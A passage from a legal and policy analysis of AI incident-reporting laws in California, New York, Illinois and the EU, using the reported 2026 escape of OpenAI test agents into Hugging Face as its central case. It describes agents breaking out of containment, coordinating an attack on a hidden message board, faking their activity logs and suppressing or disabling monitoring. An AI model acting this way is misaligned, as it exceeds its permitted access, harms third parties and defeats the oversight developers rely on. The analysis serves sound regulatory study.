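Restoring the $10 million maximum would not have changed much. With $500 million at stake, deterring concealment would still have required a 98% chance of detection. Under the $1 million maximum, the required chance would be 99.4% even if the Attorney General proved three violations instead of one. The loss of independent audits probably matters more than the smaller fine, because an auditor with access to internal records might find an incident that nobody had reported. If the chance of detection rises from 50% to 90%, the same $1 million fine can deter concealment when reporting costs nine times as much.

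For many incidents, though, a developer may lose very little by reporting. The report is confidential, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to halt a model or order a recall. If the developer has already fixed the problem and expects no lawsuits, reporting mainly takes staff time, and even a modest fine could be enough to make it report. The fine deters concealment least when the incident is most serious, because a report might then lead to an investigation, a leak to the press or a delayed release.

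The state can also learn of an unreported incident from a victim or an employee, but late amendments narrowed the group of workers SB 53 protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report that Newsom commissioned, thinks the law's effect will depend heavily on the enforcing agencies' resources. His group at Stanford University studied 13 AI companies, and only three regularly reported incidents, according to LAist.

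### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect. It concerned OpenAI's compliance with its own safety framework, so it did not test the duty to report incidents. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute.

OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under the framework, this rating required special safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

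OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said these safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on tests and the judgment of its internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

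Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project said that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the field in completing tasks on its own, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI's explanation would help it against a charge of making misleading statements, because telling readers how it interpreted the framework is some evidence of good faith. But the good-faith exception does not apply to the separate duty to follow the framework. If the case reached court, a judge would have to decide what the framework required when OpenAI released the model. Excusing a developer because its framework was ambiguous would encourage companies to write vague frameworks, though a strict ruling could also lead them to promise less.

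The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has not announced any finding on the allegation. In September 2026, the office was formally investigating the Hugging Face break-in and monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

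That month the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations during the year. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. The framework commits the company to placing each new model in a risk tier for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no such tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that older framework does not cover loss of control.

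This accusation depends less on interpretation than the one in February. SB 53 requires a large developer, when it releases a model, to publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but left them out of the summary, it may have broken that rule. If it never assigned them, it may have violated its own framework. The Midas Project could make the accusation because OpenAI had to publish both its framework and its safety reports, which anyone could compare. Nobody outside the state government can check for a missing incident report in this way.

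## The Hugging Face break-in: an incident that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and they were apparently looking for the test's answers. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other data, models or applications. Nobody reported an injury, and California officials said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state.

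### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
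| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an automated attacker has broken into its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| August 10 | A state official tells a legislative hearing that SB 53 did not require a report |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR, a research nonprofit, publish separate reports |
| September 30 | California's Attorney General serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
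| November 12 | Four advocacy groups sue five AI companies |
| November 16 | The Attorney General sues OpenAI |

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 is weak evidence of what a developer would do if no outsider had noticed anything, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. The other incidents are better evidence. According to Xinhua, OpenAI later told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. That left roughly two-thirds undisclosed, a slightly larger share than the death and injury claims Honda omitted from its early-warning reports. Honda's omissions were illegal, though, while OpenAI's probably were not.

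METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unsanctioned message board, where many of them coordinated the attack. They examined only June 26 to July 13. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

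Their report is therefore useful for establishing what the agents did, but not when OpenAI's staff should have noticed. The law firm that investigated Cruise also depended on the company's cooperation, but it could interview employees about what they knew and when. An authority needs to know this to decide whether a company reported an incident late.

### Did any of the four definitions apply?

SB 53 requires a developer to report an event only if it meets one of four definitions of a "critical safety incident". The definition covering stolen or altered model weights does not fit the break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Even if the agents had reached the weights that way, OpenAI would have had to report it under this definition only if someone had died or suffered bodily injury as a result.

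SB 53's definition covering loss of control describes the July events well, but it also requires death or bodily injury. An earlier draft would have counted property damage too. It is doubtful whether reading somebody else's datasets damages property, so even the draft might not have covered the break-in.

The break-in does not meet the definition covering catastrophic harm because the damage was too small. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct. But to meet the definition, the attack would also have had to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage.

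That leaves deception of the developer, which requires no injury. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers rely on those logs to monitor their agents, so faking them looks like a way to evade that monitoring.

The deception definition does not cover behavior in a test designed to bring it out. KQED took this to exclude the test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exemption is for tests of whether a model will deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. OpenAI might reply that hackers normally cover their tracks, so a hacking test is likely to bring out deception too. That reply would be more convincing if the agents had altered records only on the practice target.

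A harder condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 does not specify the baseline for the increase. If the baseline is what OpenAI believed in June, the risk looked much higher, because hundreds of agents had coordinated a real attack without the company noticing. But OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that its public models have, and the agents were searching for test answers, which is far less serious than killing 50 people. OpenAI could also argue that the episode revealed an existing risk without increasing it. A court could reasonably decide either way.

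### The state's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about the definitions that require injury or catastrophic harm. He may not have known about the faked logs, which bear on the deception definition, because METR published its findings 16 days after he spoke. The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it does not explain why the deception definition did not apply.

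OpenAI is not publicly known to have filed a report with the office. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, but did not say which ones. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one voluntarily without the public knowing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

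In a second disclosure, made in early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Nobody has reported injuries from this either, so the deception definition is again the only one that might apply.

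The case for a report could be stronger here than in July. If the agents were doing ordinary work, the exemption for tests would not help OpenAI. Suppressing an alert is also more deceptive than openly switching off a monitor, because staff who see no alert will assume nothing is wrong. But SB 53 covers a model that "uses" deceptive techniques, so an ability no agent had used would not count. OpenAI could also still argue that catastrophic risk had not materially increased.

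No one is publicly known to have reported these failures to the state. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries about risks from internal use, and the state might have learned of the failures that way, but only if OpenAI had included them in a risk assessment.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. The company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents while training or evaluating them, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

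The word "could" makes the definition broader than SB 53's injury requirements, because an attack would not have to succeed, but the definition is narrow in other ways. The table shows how it applies to five events, two of which come from Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed on behalf of the advocacy groups.

| Event in 2026 | Reportable under SB 53? | Within OpenAI's definition? |
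|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes |
| An OpenAI agent gains unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database | Probably not | Yes, if the data were confidential |
| OpenAI's agents compromise the company's own systems | Only if the deception definition applies | No, because the systems were not a third party's |
| OpenAI's internal agents become able to disable monitoring | Only if the deception definition applies | No, for the same reason |
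| An Anthropic model sends the Philadelphia police a false report | Probably not | No, because it did not expose confidential information |

OpenAI's definition covers the incident that had just embarrassed the company, but not the internal failures that might precede the next one. A duty to monitor would still be useful, because SB 53 does little about a developer that avoids looking for problems, and OpenAI's staff, according to the state, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. But if the amendment required only monitoring, a developer would learn more about its models without having to tell the state what it found.

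Some observers suspected OpenAI had a commercial motive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who said the new duties could form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. In 2025, OpenAI itself had told Governor Gavin Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not. The objection has limited force for now because SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary as models became more capable.

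### Wiener's criticism

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law, though his work on it was not finished. By September he was arguing that SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered the break-in. He told Mission Local that people had called the bill's supporters "doomers" and that the summer's events had proved the supporters right.

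SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, and an auditor might have asked how OpenAI contained the models it was testing. Such an audit would have been more useful than a wider reporting duty if OpenAI's staff had failed to see what the agents were doing. But an auditor who visited in January could easily have approved an environment from which more capable models escaped in June. Newsom's spokesperson said that the governor had signed SB 53 to address frontier AI and that it "was designed to be updated".

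The rule on danger thresholds that legislators cut from SB 53 would have applied that August, when OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some internal work until it had stronger security. The final law did not require the company to disclose that Astra had reached the threshold.

In early September, Wiener joined legislators from New York and Illinois in calling for a safety pact among the leading AI companies (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Such a pact could include reporting near misses, but the companies would have to agree to it.

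### Two lawsuits that do not rely on SB 53

The advocacy groups filed their suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12. One plaintiff is Public Citizen, the consumer group from the Firestone case. The groups argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and that continuing to develop them violates California's Unfair Competition Law. They want court orders, not damages. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so the groups had to use another law. They may have trouble showing that they lost money or property themselves, which the Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs.

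Four days later Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main company. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community.

In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and that its agents threatened anyone with a computer connected to the internet. The other main allegation is that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight.

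Federal prosecutors had used a similar approach against General Motors and Toyota, relying partly on the companies' reassuring statements to customers. California had already said that OpenAI owed no report, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements is mostly limited to catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law is broader. It also bans "unlawful" business practices, so Bonta could still try to use a breach of SB 53 to support his claim. He alleges that OpenAI violated its internal policies, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

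The fines could be small or large, depending on how a court counts violations. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation by each of the two defendants for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, about what OpenAI took in every five minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Counting a violation for every customer who received a misleading statement could produce a far larger sum. Bonta has also asked for any profits from the alleged violations and repayment of improperly obtained money. He also wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, which could matter more than the fines.

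The suit also shows how hard it is to investigate a developer that has no general duty to report. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In August, a coalition of 15 states had demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

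### OpenAI's defense

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the lawsuit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General.

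He has a point about the other companies, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. But a shared problem does not excuse a misleading statement, and it may even help the state show the danger was foreseeable.

His point about openness raises a more serious worry, that other developers could decide to publish less. OpenAI published a good deal that SB 53 did not require, and Bonta used some of it in his suit, including the October disclosure about monitoring. In July, KQED noted that several other developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, had revealed no similar failures, which did not mean that none had occurred. The state could follow Kaplow and Shavell's argument for rewarding confession by seeking smaller penalties for incidents that OpenAI volunteered than for those it withheld. A mandatory duty would also reduce the disadvantage of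 being candid, since rivals would have to report the same kinds of event.

### Bills since the break-in

On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package that would temporarily ban work on AI that improves itself, strengthen human oversight, set safety standards, and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) does not mention a wider trigger for incident reports or criminal penalties for concealment. Shutdown plans might have limited the damage in July, but only after somebody noticed that the agents had escaped.

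Congress also has a comprehensive AI bill before it. OpenAI and Anthropic support it, but it has not passed (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Ro Khanna, a California congressman who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he did not regret his opposition, because he wanted the federal government to regulate AI.

Criminal liability would not have changed OpenAI's duties in July. The Gree executives went to prison for withholding a report that the law clearly required. If California made it a crime to violate SB 53's current reporting duty, an executive could still lawfully keep quiet about an attack that hurt nobody, so legislators would first have to expand the kinds of incidents that must be reported.

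### Should developers have to report near misses?

A developer often cannot see the harm its model does, because the harm happens on somebody else's systems. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents authorities should hear about and tests them on ten cases. It concludes that triggers based on harm can fail when a developer sees the dangerous event but not its consequences. It would require immediate notice of stolen weights, loss of the developer's control, or help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The proposal is partly modelled on the World Health Organization's smallpox rule, under which a country must report even a single case.

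Gomez and colleagues think such early notice is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm. The Hugging Face case fits the last condition well, because Hugging Face saw an intrusion but did not know its source, and OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not know about the intrusion. There was also little time to intervene, since the attack ended long before a 15-day deadline would have expired. But severe harm was probably unlikely, because the agents were trying to get test answers. These conditions support a duty to report stolen weights more clearly than a duty to report every escape from a test.

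A duty to report near misses could have prevented the attack only by prompting action before July. According to Bonta, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. If staff recognized an escape and ignored it, a duty to report it might have forced them to stop and investigate. If they missed the signs, they had nothing to report, and better monitoring would have done more good.

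Reports of small incidents can also reveal a pattern. Gomez and colleagues point out that EU rules require financial firms to count computer failures with the same root cause together when deciding whether to report them. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident and has no such rule. A regulator that had received reports of OpenAI's 80 losses of control as they happened might have seen that containment was failing repeatedly, even if no single escape seemed important.

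The main argument against requiring reports of near misses is volume. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that frequent alerts already burden the staff who check them at AI companies. A state disaster agency could have the same problem. Eighty reports from one developer would be manageable; by comparison, the FDA receives more than a million device reports a year. But the advocacy groups say AI companies have been investigating thousands of attacks and similar events, and a loosely worded reporting duty could cover most of them.

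Legislators would also have to define a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, and no agreement on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If 700 agents join one attack, a developer could count 700 incidents or one. Gomez and colleagues designed their criteria to include near misses, but the criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they list as a near miss.

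Another objection is that developers might run fewer difficult tests if they had to report every escape. California could limit this effect by requiring prompt reports only when an agent reaches systems outside the company or interferes with monitoring during ordinary work. Developers could report other escapes as quarterly counts, much as carmakers report complaints, so that the state could notice a sudden rise without reading thousands of written accounts.

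The first report on a serious escape could be short. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behavior, including whether agents deceived people or worked together. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months but says a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A developer could therefore tell the state within a few days which outside systems its agents had reached, and explain the cause later.

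## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

From January 1, 2027, developers of the largest AI models will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York and Illinois, compared with 15 days in California. Both states copied California's definition of an incident almost word for word, so the shorter deadline will apply to the same narrow set of events. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

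### What New York requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole text of the earlier bill.

The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which should include any model sold nationwide. It exempts academic research at New York's universities. As in California, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the Attorney General can fine only large ones for failing to report.

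The 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The reasonable-belief test is clearer than California's undefined "discovering", and it makes it harder for a developer to hold back a report while a committee deliberates, as General Motors did. Counting from the later of the two moments, as a developer might argue the "or" allows, would make the test pointless, because a developer always has grounds for a belief by the time it makes a formal determination. But the Act does not presume that a developer knows what a careful one would have found out, so a company that never looked at its logs may have no facts to report.

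New York kept California's 24-hour rule for incidents that put people in imminent danger.

Incident reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office must review the reports, may share them with other agencies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The reports are exempt from the public-records law, but from 2028 the office will produce an annual report with anonymized totals. The office can also write rules, but the Act does not expressly allow it to inspect a developer's files.

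Large developers must register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must name their main owners and three contacts, and renew the registration every two years. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to register or fails to correct false information in its registration. Failing to report an incident carries no daily fine.

The office is very new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September. The office opened registration on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce AI law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers must pay the office's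 running costs, so it could grow without competing for money from the state's general budget.

New York also adopted California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its narrow record-retention rule, which covers redacted information but not incident logs or test results.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the higher fine would do little to deter a developer that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars by reporting.

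### What the amendment removed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have been much tougher on concealment.

| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who could be fined | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
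| Near misses | Theft or escape of model weights, unauthorized use, critical failure of controls, or behavior no user requested, if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Only deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Recipient of reports | Attorney General and the state's emergency-services division | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
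| Records | Unredacted safety protocol, tests and test results, kept while the model is deployed and for five more years | Unredacted versions of published documents, kept for five years |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Attorney General could seek an injunction | No such provision |

Adopting California's definition removed most near misses from the reporting duty. Under the June bill, a developer whose weights were stolen would have had 72 hours to report the theft if it increased the risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under the final law, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until somebody is hurt. The June bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in too, since OpenAI's controls had failed and its agents were doing something no user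 had asked for. OpenAI could still have denied that the episode showed an increased risk of critical harm, but it could not have avoided reporting just because nobody was hurt.

Under the June definition, an AI agent that installed a program to finish a task might have been engaging in behavior "other than at the request of a user". Agents do this sort of thing constantly, so developers would have had to apply the condition about increased risk to a very large number of events, even though it would have excluded most of them.

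The final law's shorter list of records may matter as much as its smaller fines. The June bill required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, so an investigator in 2029 could have rerun a test from 2027 and checked the developer's account of it. The final law is stricter on one point. The June bill banned false statements only if the developer made them knowingly, and the Attorney General no longer has to prove that.

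The new office might be able to restore part of what the legislators cut. It can make rules imposing "additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency, and the Act gives follow-up information after an incident as an example. The office could try to require quarterly counts of escapes from test environments. A developer would probably object that an agency cannot add kinds of incident that the Legislature deliberately left out.

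MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts included provisions for third-party audits and whistleblower protection that the final law omits.

### What Illinois added

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It has the same thresholds, incident definition and maximum fines as New York's law, and the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Its 72-hour period has only one starting point, when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer gains no time by postponing a formal decision.

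SB 315 requires developers to report to both Illinois's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. This is a small but sensible improvement on New York's arrangement, because the Attorney General, who alone can sue over a missing report, will not depend on another office to pass reports on.

Illinois also protects employees who tell the authorities about a violation or a catastrophic danger, if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on any investigation. Seven anonymous employees told the FDA about EndoVascular's missing reports, so these provisions may do more than the fines to help detect violations. SB 315 would not protect an engineer in another department who happened to see an incident, although the state's general Whistleblower Act might.

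### What an auditor could find

Illinois's audit requirement has no counterpart in California or New York, as Latham & Watkins points out in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From January 1, 2028, every large developer must hire a third party each year to check its compliance with section 10 of the Act. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

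Section 10 covers the developer's published safety framework, its summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, outside the audit, so an auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident to the state within 72 hours.

An auditor could still come across an unreported incident. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow it. To test compliance, a competent auditor would ask which events staff considered and why they classified them as they did. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls. Another part of the Act suggests the drafters may have expected audits to go further. It lets developers follow a federal reporting law instead of the Illinois one only if the federal law requires audits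 of "critical safety incident reporting" equivalent to those in Illinois.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are understandable if a company fears theft of its secrets, but they make it harder for an auditor to compare hundreds of log entries or to prove later what the logs contained.

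The bigger weakness is that the auditor gives its report to the developer, not the state. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the authorities. The Act does not require the auditor to alert anyone to an unreported incident. A developer could try to redact the relevant passage on grounds of cybersecurity or trade secrets, but it would ordinarily have to describe and justify the redaction, which might give the Attorney General a reason to investigate. The developer must keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so it should still exist if an investigator asks for it.

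Suppose an unreported incident has a 20% chance of coming to light through victims, employees or the press, and an auditor would uncover 30% of those that otherwise stay hidden. The audit raises the chance of detection to 44%. A $1 million fine then deters concealment when reporting would cost up to about $786,000, compared with $250,000 without the audit. The 30% is a guess and assumes that the auditor's findings reach the state. Even with audits, the fine would be far too small to deter a company from concealing an incident that could delay a major product.

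How much an auditor finds will depend on whether the developer chooses the evidence. An AI auditor who accepts the safety team's list of incidents is in the same position as the FDA inspector who had only EndoVascular's own list of complaints. An auditor who samples the raw activity logs and compares them with the list has a much better chance of finding omissions. Audits are probably best at finding mistakes like Honda's blank date fields, which nobody had tried to hide. A developer that wants to hide something could keep fewer logs, since Illinois doesn't generally require developers to keep them either.

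### One incident in three states

In a hypothetical case, a large developer's model is in use nationwide. Over a weekend in January 2027, an agent doing routine work for the developer escapes its controls, gets into an Ohio warehouse's computer system and starts a conveyor belt, which breaks a worker's hand. At 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, the developer's safety team reads logs that link the agent to the injury.

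This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so the developer must report it in all three states, even though the injury happened in a fourth.

| State | Report due | Recipient | Maximum fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Thursday, January 14, 9 a.m. | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million |
| Illinois | Thursday, January 14, 9 a.m. | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million |
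| California | Tuesday, January 26 | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million |

If the agent is still loose and could seriously injure somebody else, the developer must also alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

Now suppose the safety team spends the week debating whether the event was a "loss of control" and decides on Friday morning that it was. In Illinois, the report is already a day late. It is probably late in New York too, although the developer could argue it has until the following Monday. In California, the developer could say it discovered the incident only on Friday and has until January 30.

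If the worker had been at lunch and the conveyor had caused $2 million in damage, the developer would not have to report the incident to any of the three states unless the agent had also deceived the developer. New York's June 2025 bill would probably have required a report by Thursday.

Having three recipients also lets the authorities catch a developer that reports to one state but not another. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would expose selective reporting quickly, but it would not expose a developer that reported to no one.

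### Could Washington override the state laws?

Congress can preempt, or displace, state law by passing a statute. President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without one. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The order does not itself override any state law, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains, so developers must still comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

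No court has settled the question. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any ruling. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has opposed each of these moves. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and EPIC has told the commission that the agency lacks that authority too.

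The argument is different in Congress, which does have that power. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected. Whatever the draft's faults, the federal audits might have detected more concealment than any state law now in force.

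The same two members have since introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is more directly relevant to reporting duties. Broadband Breakfast says it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption," under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

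Supporters of preemption want one national rule so that developers do not face a different law in every state. The White House has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The objection to a patchwork of state laws is weak so far for incident reports, though it would be stronger if ten states each demanded their own audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice. In the warehouse example, a developer could send nearly the same short statement to every recipient by Thursday. New York can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal law, with a copy to the state.

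Pritzker responded that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. If Congress barred state reporting duties before creating a federal one, developers would have no duty to report to anyone. A federal law would be easier to justify if it added something the states lack, such as inspectors with the technical skill and legal power to search a developer's logs, which New York's new office is far from having.

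Floor preemption would leave courts or an agency to decide which law protects people more. For example, Congress could require developers to report stolen weights within 15 days, even if no one was hurt. New York's deadline would be shorter, but its duty would begin only after the theft caused an injury.

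## The EU AI Act: serious-incident reports on models with systemic risk

The European Union can fine a large AI developer far more than California, New York or Illinois can, because its maximum fine rises with the company's revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2, 2025. A year later, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine developers that fail to report them.

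Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Failing to document an incident is itself a breach, whereas California has no general rule requiring developers to document incidents.

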